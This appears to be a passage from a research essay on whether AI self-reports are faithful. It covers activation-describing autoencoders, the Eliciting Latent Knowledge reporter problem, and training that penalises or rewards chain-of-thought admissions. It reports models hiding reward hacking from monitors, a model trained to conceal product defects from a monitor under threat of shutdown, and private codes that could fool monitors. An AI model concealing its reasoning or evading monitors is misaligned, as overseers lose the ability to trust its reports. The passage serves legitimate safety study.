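In *Translating Neuralese*, one version of belief-matching compared the listener's belief with the speaker's actual state. Reconstruction does something similar, with *h* as the state, *z* as the message and the reconstructor as the listener. For squared error, the best possible estimate is the average of all the activations for which the verbaliser would write *z*:

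R*(z) = E[h | z]

A Bayesian listener who knew which descriptions the verbaliser tends to give for which activations would compute the same average. The loss then measures how widely the possible activations still vary around that average after the listener has read the text.

But an average contains much less information than a full belief. Suppose one description leads a listener to think that a component of the activation is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Another leads the listener to give it a 3/4 chance of being 0 and a 1/8 chance each of being −2 or 2. Both beliefs have an average of 0 and an expected squared error of 1, so ordinary training rewards the two descriptions equally. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) proposes a training signal that can distinguish such cases. In its experiments on Qwen, Gemma and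 Apertus models, ordinary training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour, but also added unsupported details and made the writing worse. The richer signal kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth of both problems.

The reconstructor also differs from an ordinary reader because it trains alongside the verbaliser and learns how the verbaliser uses words, much like the reader in the previous section who had studied how the model uses Report 2. A person who opens the tool for the first time reads the description as ordinary English. A low loss is evidence that the reconstructor has learned something from the text, but it doesn't show what that person comes to believe.

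### Rhymes, Russian and invented quotations

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on the reconstruction score. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and read the description of its activation at the end of that line. The description kept mentioning a rabbit, and the model went on to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers added the difference between them, Δ, to the model's own activation at that position:

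h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it changed the rhyme in the older Claude Haiku 3.5.

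The description passes this intervention test, though not reliably. But the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the edit might just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked the model for a random odd number, while a line in its instructions rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, without naming any number, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The set-up is fragile, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

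The descriptions also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only plausible clue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept referring to the language the model would later use and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is strong support for the descriptions, because the training data exist independently of what the verbaliser writes.

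Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the text follows the activation by doing arithmetic on activations. In the classic example, adding the vectors for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give "queen". When they passed such combinations to the verbalisers of four open models, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the expected word, and almost none named the subtracted one. A verbaliser that only wrote plausible text on a related theme would not distinguish the subtracted word from the added ones.

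Single claims are much less reliable. The descriptions often invent quotations or name things that the original text never mentions. For instance, the description of a passage about Korean historical records cited a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more often true than names or quotations, and that claims which recurred at several neighbouring positions were more often true than the rest. They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. Both differences were too noisy to show which individual claims to trust.

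The researchers could only do this for claims about the original text, which anyone can check. Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to verify, and the verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out a sum as 491 before a rigged tool returned 492, and that the model reported its own result. A separate method that traces causes through the network supported this account.

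### Swapping the words

Kevin Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that people will understand a description correctly. Suppose, for example, that a verbaliser writes only "rabbit" or "mouse", depending on which word the model plans to use, and the reconstructor turns these words into the activations *r* and *m*. If we swap the two words in everything the verbaliser writes, and make the reconstructor swap them back before it reads, the reconstruction score stays the same, but a person reading the description will think the model plans to use the other word.

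| The model plans | Original description | Description after the swap | Reconstruction in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rabbit" | "rabbit" | "mouse" | *r* |
| "mouse" | "mouse" | "rabbit" | *m* |

The general proof is just as short. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and σ any one-to-one relabelling of texts. The new verbaliser writes σ(V(h)), and the new reconstructor applies σ⁻¹ before R. The result is

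R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

Every reconstruction is unchanged, so any score that depends only on the activations and their reconstructions is also unchanged. The two trained models only need to use the descriptions in the same way, as with Lewis's lanterns. But someone who reads the new descriptions as English gets different claims, which in the example are always wrong.

The proof applies to the reconstruction score, but real training also includes the penalty. If the verbaliser learned in the warm start to write "rabbit" for *r*, the penalty would discourage it from switching to "mouse". The meanings of the words therefore seem to depend mostly on the warm start. Denamganaï reports an experiment by Zhang and Turner that suggests how strong this dependence is. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way and another whose warm start taught it to make implausible claims. The second explained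 nearly as much of the variance as the first (0.68 versus 0.70), but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the first. Joint training had barely corrected the bad start, and it had reduced the ordinary system's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

Other tests can detect some private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the snippets and translated them into French, and the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This makes a code hidden in the exact wording unlikely, although a false claim would survive translation as well as a true one. Steering the model with an edited description could expose a swap like the one above. In the swapped system, changing "mouse" to "rabbit" in the description would make the model rhyme with "mouse". In the actual experiment, the rhyme matched the edited text. This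 is evidence, which a reconstruction score could not provide, that "rabbit" and "mouse" had their English meanings there.

### True accounts and close rivals

Denamganaï also measured what readers could learn from the descriptions, using the public autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short, true accounts of aspects such as what the user had asked for. It then wrote up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. Various readers, called *monitors*, had to pick out the true account using the conversation, an activation from near its end, or the description of that activation. In an easier test, the alternatives were accurate accounts of other conversations.

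A monitor's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But a monitor might recognise the true account from its style alone. To allow for this, each monitor repeated the test with evidence from the wrong conversation, which gives a floor, and

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A language model that read the descriptions scored 0.615 with a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. The table shows results for 96 conversations with Qwen. In the last column, a paraphrase replaces the true account, so that its similarity in wording to the rivals can't help.

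| Monitor and evidence | Score for finding the right conversation | Gain against close rivals | Gain when paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, conversation | 0.970 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Language model, description | 0.857 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| Qwen's own reconstructor, description | 0.786 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemma's reconstructor, description | 0.806 | 18.1% | 7.3% |
| Linear probe, activation | 0.857 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

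The reconstructors act as monitors by converting the description and each account into activations and choosing the account whose activation is closest to the description's. On paraphrased accounts, their gains and the probe's are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The descriptions therefore usually show which conversation the activation came from, but do little to help decide between similar claims about it. For Gemma, the language model gained about twice as much from the descriptions (26%, or 25% with paraphrases), but this is only a quarter of what it gained from the conversation.

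A private code doesn't seem to be the cause. If Qwen's verbaliser and reconstructor had shared one, Qwen's reconstructor should have done better than Gemma's with Qwen's descriptions, but it didn't. Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor may share some private conventions, because Gemma's reconstructor gained 12.2 percentage points more from Gemma's descriptions than Qwen's reconstructor did. The difference reversed with paraphrased accounts, and Denamganaï can't explain why. In any case, both systems failed to separate true accounts from close rivals.

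Two other ways of turning activations into text did no better. The logit lens, which here listed the 30 tokens the model seemed closest to producing, gave the language model a gain of at most 7%. Such lists also break up longer ideas. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) points out that a method of this kind may show only "black" when the activation carries information about a black hole. An activation oracle for Gemma, asked to "Describe this text", gave a gain of 19%. This may underestimate oracles, because they learn to answer specific questions and this request was not among them. But specific questions cause problems too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by 10%, and that an oracle may invent an answer from cues in the question.

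The descriptions could be faithful to the activations despite the low gains. A single activation near the end of a conversation may no longer contain the detail that distinguishes a true account from its rival, in which case even a faithful description would be useless for this test. The probe's weak results are consistent with this explanation.

### Whether a hint caused the answer

In another experiment, Denamganaï could show that the information was there. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter after seeing a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The hint changed the answer in some prompts and pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway in others. These two kinds of prompt look alike, and the only way to distinguish them is to run the model without the hint. Monitors had to decide whether the hint drove the answer or the answer was the model's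 own. The experiment matches the invented case of the note, except that the report is a description of an activation.

A linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished the two cases fairly well. It scored 0.73 and 0.72 on two sets of questions for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where guessing gives 0.5. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma at that position mentioned a hint. They described the question, its topic and the fact that an answer was due. No monitor that read them gained more than 8%.

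Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a monitor that could answer the questions correctly could have scored well without using any information about the model. Denamganaï therefore also scored the monitors on just the hints that pointed to wrong options, and the monitors' gains stayed within the same limit. For Qwen, the probe still worked on a set of questions where this shortcut was unavailable.

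Under the content-matching standard, these descriptions contain nothing false about the hint but leave out a decisive cause. A reader who starts undecided between the two accounts stays undecided. An intervention test can't be applied because the descriptions contain no claim about the hint to edit. However, the experiment covers only one position in each prompt, and descriptions at other positions might mention the hint.

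Bazzani and Mossing (2026) ran a related test on Qwen3-8B in November, reported in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They showed Qwen 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen answered that last question wrongly, a language model read a description of the activation at the last square and judged whether the mark had caused the error. The judge's scores improved during the first 100 rounds of training, but the other 400 rounds and changes to the method did not raise them further. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. Denamganaï's probes count against this as a general explanation, although Denamganaï tested different models with different hints. It seems at least as likely that the information is present but takes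 up too small a part of the activation for training to reward mentioning it.

### Identifying a state and describing what it does

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction would be the wrong test even if every word had its ordinary meaning. They imagine a state described as occurring with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part of the description identifies the state, and the second describes what it does. If the first part is enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, deleting the second would not lower the score. Replacing the second part with a false purpose, such as guessing the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words changed the reconstructor's estimate of the activation, so the score does not measure whether the stated purpose is true.

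"The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. An autoencoder could therefore get a respectable score for identification largely by quoting the text instead of describing the activation. One version that read activations from 12 positions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the original on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

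Šekrst and Geld interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the topic helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones, but if reconstruction rewarded truth, both would be equally useless. The difference is what one would expect if the reconstructor only needs words that point to roughly the right region. Every deleted claim was also about the original text, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims of purpose.

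Defenders of the method can reply that the steering experiments did test such claims. "Even numbers are rewarded" describes what the model stands to gain, and changing "rewarded" to "penalised" moved the model's choices in the direction the edit implies. If such words contributed nothing, the edit would have had no effect. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word merely led the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and that steering the model, not the reconstruction score, showed that this region matters. They add that the state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

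The reply shows that words about rewards can carry information that affects behaviour. But relying on evidence from an intervention concedes the main point. Šekrst and Geld suggest a practical test based on this kind of intervention. Researchers would edit the part of a description that states a purpose and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score provides no support for that part. If it does, they can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model and see whether its behaviour changes as the edited text implies. This would take fairly little extra work, because the reconstructor already exists.

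The descriptions are hardest to check where people most want to use them. According to Anthropic, descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The difference is informative even if "suspected" is the wrong word for the state. But nobody can check what the model really believed the way they can check whether a passage mentions a particular chronicle.

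### Better reconstruction and better descriptions

How useful the descriptions are depends on the task. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language, phrasing each request in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, the model was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the original text. Apart from what the models learned in training, the descriptions can't contain more information about the writer than the text does, but they evidently made that information easier to use. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained enough clues for a stronger model.

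The same experiments show that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better descriptions. All the test scores rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and naming the method the model might have used to solve a maths problem. Bazzani and Mossing think training may replace information useful to a reader with information useful to the reconstructor.

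The researchers also tried rewarding truth directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description's claims with the original text and likely continuations, and rewarded accurate ones. The descriptions became considerably more accurate, and the only clear loss was that they less often revealed concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. When the researchers applied a similar reward throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, it described a Korean language programme's announcement as being about an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". The standard version named a "Korean language club at Loyola Chicago", which is more specific but probably wrong, since the announcement offered Cornell gift cards as a prize.

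Even unreliable descriptions can give an investigator something to follow up. Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked AI auditors to find it without access to the training data. Auditors that could read descriptions found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, while those with other tools found it in less than 3%. Anthropic has also used descriptions in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. But the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so the company considers it impractical to use on every position in a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training.

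## What happens when reports are trained to meet a standard

When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded a verbaliser for accurate claims throughout its training, it made fewer false claims, but mainly because it became vaguer. Developers run this risk whenever they train a model on a measure of faithfulness. Before training, faithful reports may well score higher than unfaithful ones, which makes the measure useful. But training favours anything that raises the score, and becoming more faithful may not be the easiest way to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

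### The tampered camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor might represent the theft internally, but a person watching the video would see nothing wrong.

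The owners therefore want a *reporter*, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" The obvious way to train one is to have people answer the question for many videos and reward the reporter for giving the same answers. At least two very different reporters would do well. A *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

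| What happened | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera working | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, screen in front of the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data consist of 1,000 videos from a working camera, both reporters get every answer right. If ten of the videos show the screen and nobody notices, the human simulator still matches all 1,000 labels, but the direct translator matches only 990. Training would then favour the human simulator because it repeats people's mistakes.

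Leaving out every doubtful video would only restore the tie. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue that training could still favour the human simulator, because it may be easier to learn. A powerful predictor might represent the vault in concepts very unlike ours, which would make translation harder, while human judgement would stay about as hard to imitate as before. They considered many remedies, such as preferring reporters that need less computation, and described how each could fail. Because they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, they show only that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually will.

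Each of the three standards can tell the two reporters apart, but only with something that the training data lack:

- **Belief-matching** needs someone to establish the truth without the camera, for example by opening the vault. If the evaluator instead treats a careful viewer's conclusion as the right belief, the human simulator gets a perfect score.
- **Content-matching** needs a way to read "the diamond is there" from the predictor's activations. A probe trained on videos from a working camera won't do, because it could equally well have learned to detect "the camera shows a diamond".
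- **An intervention test** needs a change that separates the diamond from its picture. Experimenters could remove the diamond and put up a screen themselves. They could also alter the internal activity that represents the diamond and leave the predicted image alone, but they would have to find that activity first.

Staging a theft is the most practical of these, and planted hints work in much the same way. But staging a theft covers only the kinds of tampering that people can think of. A reporter could learn to translate in those cases and keep simulating a human viewer in all the others.

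### Penalising what the model admits

A penalty on the content of a report can make the report less complete without making the model behave any better. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is calculated instead of doing the task properly.

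Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model, including Argon. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

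The 61% fall overstates how many admissions disappeared. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 89 acknowledged and 11 unacknowledged, and the total rose by 26%, as the suspicious features did. It would take 126 at the end, about 80 acknowledged and 46 unacknowledged. On this rough estimate, unacknowledged shortcuts quadrupled, while acknowledged ones fell by only a tenth. The model probably also used fewer of the telltale words when it did mention a shortcut.

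Anyone reading only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating much less. Google knew otherwise because it could also recognise shortcuts from the solutions themselves. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

OpenAI has also graded chains of thought by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines the company's account of what followed. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about releasing the affected models. The evidence did not rule out that the models had learned not to mention worrying things, such as a goal of gaining power. The reviewer gave this a probability of perhaps 3%.

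Keeping the grader from seeing the reasoning helps, but may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that rewarding only the output can still change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Second, because the output depends on the reasoning, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, and rewarding that output then reinforces the reasoning as well. The paper proposes a remedy for each, and together these improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

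If developers reward admissions instead of penalising them, a model can earn the reward by admitting everything. Karvonen and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B similarly cited the user's opinion almost as often when it had made no difference to the answer as when it had. A useful reward would also have to penalise false admissions, which requires the developer to know what caused the answer.

### Changing the report or the behaviour

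Prediction tests avoid some of these difficulties, because a model's behavior on a changed input is easy to observe. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns such a test into a training method. The method rewards a chain of thought if another model, the simulator, can use it to predict the first model's answers to changed versions of the question.

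But a model can also become easier to predict by changing what it does. Suppose training leads it to write "I always choose the first option" and then always choose the first option. The simulator will predict every answer correctly and the report will be true, but the model will have a worse way of answering questions.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat this kind of training as part of a much larger family. They propose to score groups of a model's responses together with a function φ, which is 0 if the responses are consistent with one another and −1 if they are not. For a chain of thought, the researcher changes a factor that the chain presented as decisive, and φ is 0 if the chain explains the difference between the two results. One version of the training maximises

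L(θ) + λ E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the usual training objective, E[φ] for the average consistency score, and λ for how much consistency counts.

Pres and colleagues distinguish *self-description*, which changes what a model says about itself to fit its behaviour, from *self-alignment*, which changes the behaviour to fit the description. In the case of the note that names option B, a model that begins by denying the note's influence has three ways to become consistent:

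| What training changes | Answer with the note | Answer without it | Report | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | B | C | The note had no influence | −1 |
| The report | B | C | The note decided my answer | 0 |
| The answer with the note | C | C | The note had no influence | 0 |
| The answer without the note | B | B | The note had no influence | 0 |

If C is correct, the third row is the best result, because the model now ignores a misleading note and its denial has become true. The last row is worse than the starting point, because the model now gives the wrong answer even without the note. The consistency score is the same for all three. The usual objective L can distinguish them if someone knows the right answer, which is one reason to train on both L and consistency.

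Pres and colleagues welcome changes in either direction and expect each to help the other. They warn that a model could satisfy φ without being useful, for example by being so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. To prevent this, they suggest also rewarding helpful and specific responses, or limiting how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. They also cite experiments in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with users.

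The main difficulty for an evaluator is that a high score after training doesn't show how the model reached its answers before training. When the explanation comes after the answer, developers can avoid this by training a separate copy of the model to explain and leaving the model that answers unchanged. They can't do this with a chain of thought, because changing the chain may change the answer.

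Consistency also doesn't guarantee honesty, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge. People judging explanations are easily swayed by plausible ones, and a model could consistently behave well, and describe itself accordingly, whenever it expects scrutiny. Pres and colleagues reply that deception becomes harder to keep up as the checks cover more situations, and that a model trained to describe itself might report an intention to deceive. The first reply is reasonable only to the extent that the checks cover situations in which the model would behave differently, since the human simulator in the vault, for example, would pass any number of checks in which the camera works.

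### Rewarding information about the output

Another approach, from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows, whatever that output is, instead of grading its content. No one has to label behaviour as good or bad, and no monitor takes part in the training, so the model gets no feedback about how to evade one. Earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly produced only small and inconsistent gains.

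With X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and O for the output, the quantity to maximise is the conditional mutual information

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H measures uncertainty. The formula subtracts the uncertainty about the output that remains after reading both prompt and chain from the uncertainty after reading the prompt alone. To estimate it, the researchers sample several chains for the same prompt, each with its output, and have the model calculate how probable each output would be after each chain. The reward for a chain *z* with output *o* is

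reward = (1/|o|) [ln p(o | x, z) − ln (average of p(o | x, z′) over all the sampled chains z′)]

where |o| is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose a model writes two chains, and the first leads to the one-token answer "B". If "B" has a probability of 0.9 after the first chain and 0.1 after the second, the average is 0.5 and the first chain earns ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If "B" has a probability of 0.9 after both, the first chain earns nothing, because reading it would not help anyone predict the answer.

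Anwar and colleagues add two restrictions. They cap the reward at its 75th percentile among the chains for each prompt, so training concentrates on the less informative chains. They also penalise the model when its outputs after a given chain differ from the original model's. Without this penalty, a model could raise its score by giving its chains new private meanings.

They tested the method on three models whose chains earlier training had made less informative. The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to write shorter chains on difficult science questions. A language model rated each chain from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the necessary reasoning and whether a person could follow it. The earlier training had lowered the combined score from 3.79 to 3.48. The method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics problems not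 used in training, it recovered only 24%. Simply rewarding longer chains did about as well here, so this is the weakest of the three results.

The second was a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had learned to write programs that pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones, and to conceal this from a monitor. The third was a customer-support version of GPT-OSS-120B, trained on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects and described a monitor and the threat of a shutdown. In the table, "misbehaviour" means cheating on the tests or explicitly denying a defect. The figures in the last row are approximate because they are the misbehaviour rate multiplied by the share of misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

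| | Programming, before | Programming, after | Support, before | Support, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour | 86.3% | 26.6% | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Share of it that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Misbehaviour that went unnoticed | 85% | 17% | 34% | 2% |

These are large improvements, and longer chains don't explain them. A programming model rewarded only for length wrote chains of nearly the same length, but the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating. The restriction on outputs had mixed effects. Without it, the monitor caught more of the cheating in programs (54.5%) but raised false alarms about five times as often. In the support task, dropping the restriction eliminated the denials.

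Unnoticed cheating fell mostly because the programming model cheated less. If the model had cheated less but remained just as hard to catch, unnoticed cheating would still have dropped from 85% to 26%. Anwar and colleagues call this *replacement*, in which the model moves to a different chain and output. In *revelation*, the model keeps its behaviour and exposes it in the chain. To find out which had happened, they combined chains from one version of the model with outputs from the other. The trained model did better mostly because it wrote chains that the original model would also have turned into correct programs. Replacement resembles the self-alignment of Pres and colleagues, although here nobody told the model which behaviour was better.

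There is some evidence that the reports improved too. Before training, the programming model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that only listed the expected test results. After training, its chain more often described what the program did. The method also helped with a model whose chains had not been deliberately degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from part of the chain whether the response would be safe. Its balanced accuracy (50% for guessing) rose from 64–68% to 70–75%, even though the chains became shorter. In these tests, the chains did not influence the answers more than before, but the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then did not follow it.

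### Information that people cannot read

A chain can carry a lot of information about an output and still be unreadable. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, shows that mutual information above zero between the chain and the output is necessary but not sufficient for a monitor to work. The monitor may be unable to extract the information, which the paper calls the *information gap*, or it may use what it extracts less well than an ideal monitor would (*elicitation error*).

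The swap of "rabbit" and "mouse" that defeats reconstruction training works here as well. If σ is again a one-to-one relabelling of texts, then

I(O; σ(Z) | X) = I(O; Z | X)

A chain in a private code is therefore exactly as good as the same chain in English. The penalty on changed outputs discourages a model from inventing such a code, because the original model would not respond correctly to the new wording. But the penalty would also preserve any existing code. For example, the model behind Report 3, which writes "compare the dates" when the note names B, would have to keep responding to that phrase as before.

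The objective has a further limit, unrelated to codes. Suppose a model almost always answers B when the note is in the prompt, and outputs only that letter. Anyone who has the prompt and knows the model can already predict the output, so H(O | X) is close to zero and no chain can add much information. Report 1, which admits the note's influence, would then score no higher than Report 4, which denies it. The objective rewards a chain for revealing what the model will do, which need not include why. An overseer who wants to catch cheating in a program may not mind, because they care about the program's content, but someone who wants to know whether a note decided a diagnosis would learn nothing from a higher score.

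Anwar and colleagues distinguish three problems: a chain of thought may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form people can't easily understand, or a monitor may misjudge a clear chain. They designed their method to address the first because the other two hardly matter if the information is absent. It is still unknown whether the gains would survive further training or a model that actively tried to evade monitoring.

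### Effects of ordinary training

Chains of thought can become less informative even if nobody trains them to meet any standard. OpenAI's November 2026 study of how training affects monitorability used two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can reason without writing a chain of thought, since a model that is good at this can leave its reasoning out of the text. The second is *controllability*, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its chain should look like. A highly controllable model might be able to hide its reasoning from a monitor.

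OpenAI found that the causes differ. Models reason better without a chain of thought if their initial training on large amounts of text gives them a lower *perplexity*, meaning that they assign higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Better prediction is the main aim of the initial training, so developers can't easily avoid improving reasoning without a chain of thought unless they give up general progress. OpenAI expects more capable models to be harder to monitor based on these two measures, though it calls both imperfect.

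Controllability was low in March 2026, when OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and found that they followed instructions about their chains of thought in only 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. The models often wrote in the chain that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. By October, Cheng had pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chains than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

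Neither measure shows that a model's reports are unfaithful, because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. According to Anwar and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes its reasoning out but can suppress information when told to. They suggest tracking how often models suppress information without being told to, separately from whether they can.
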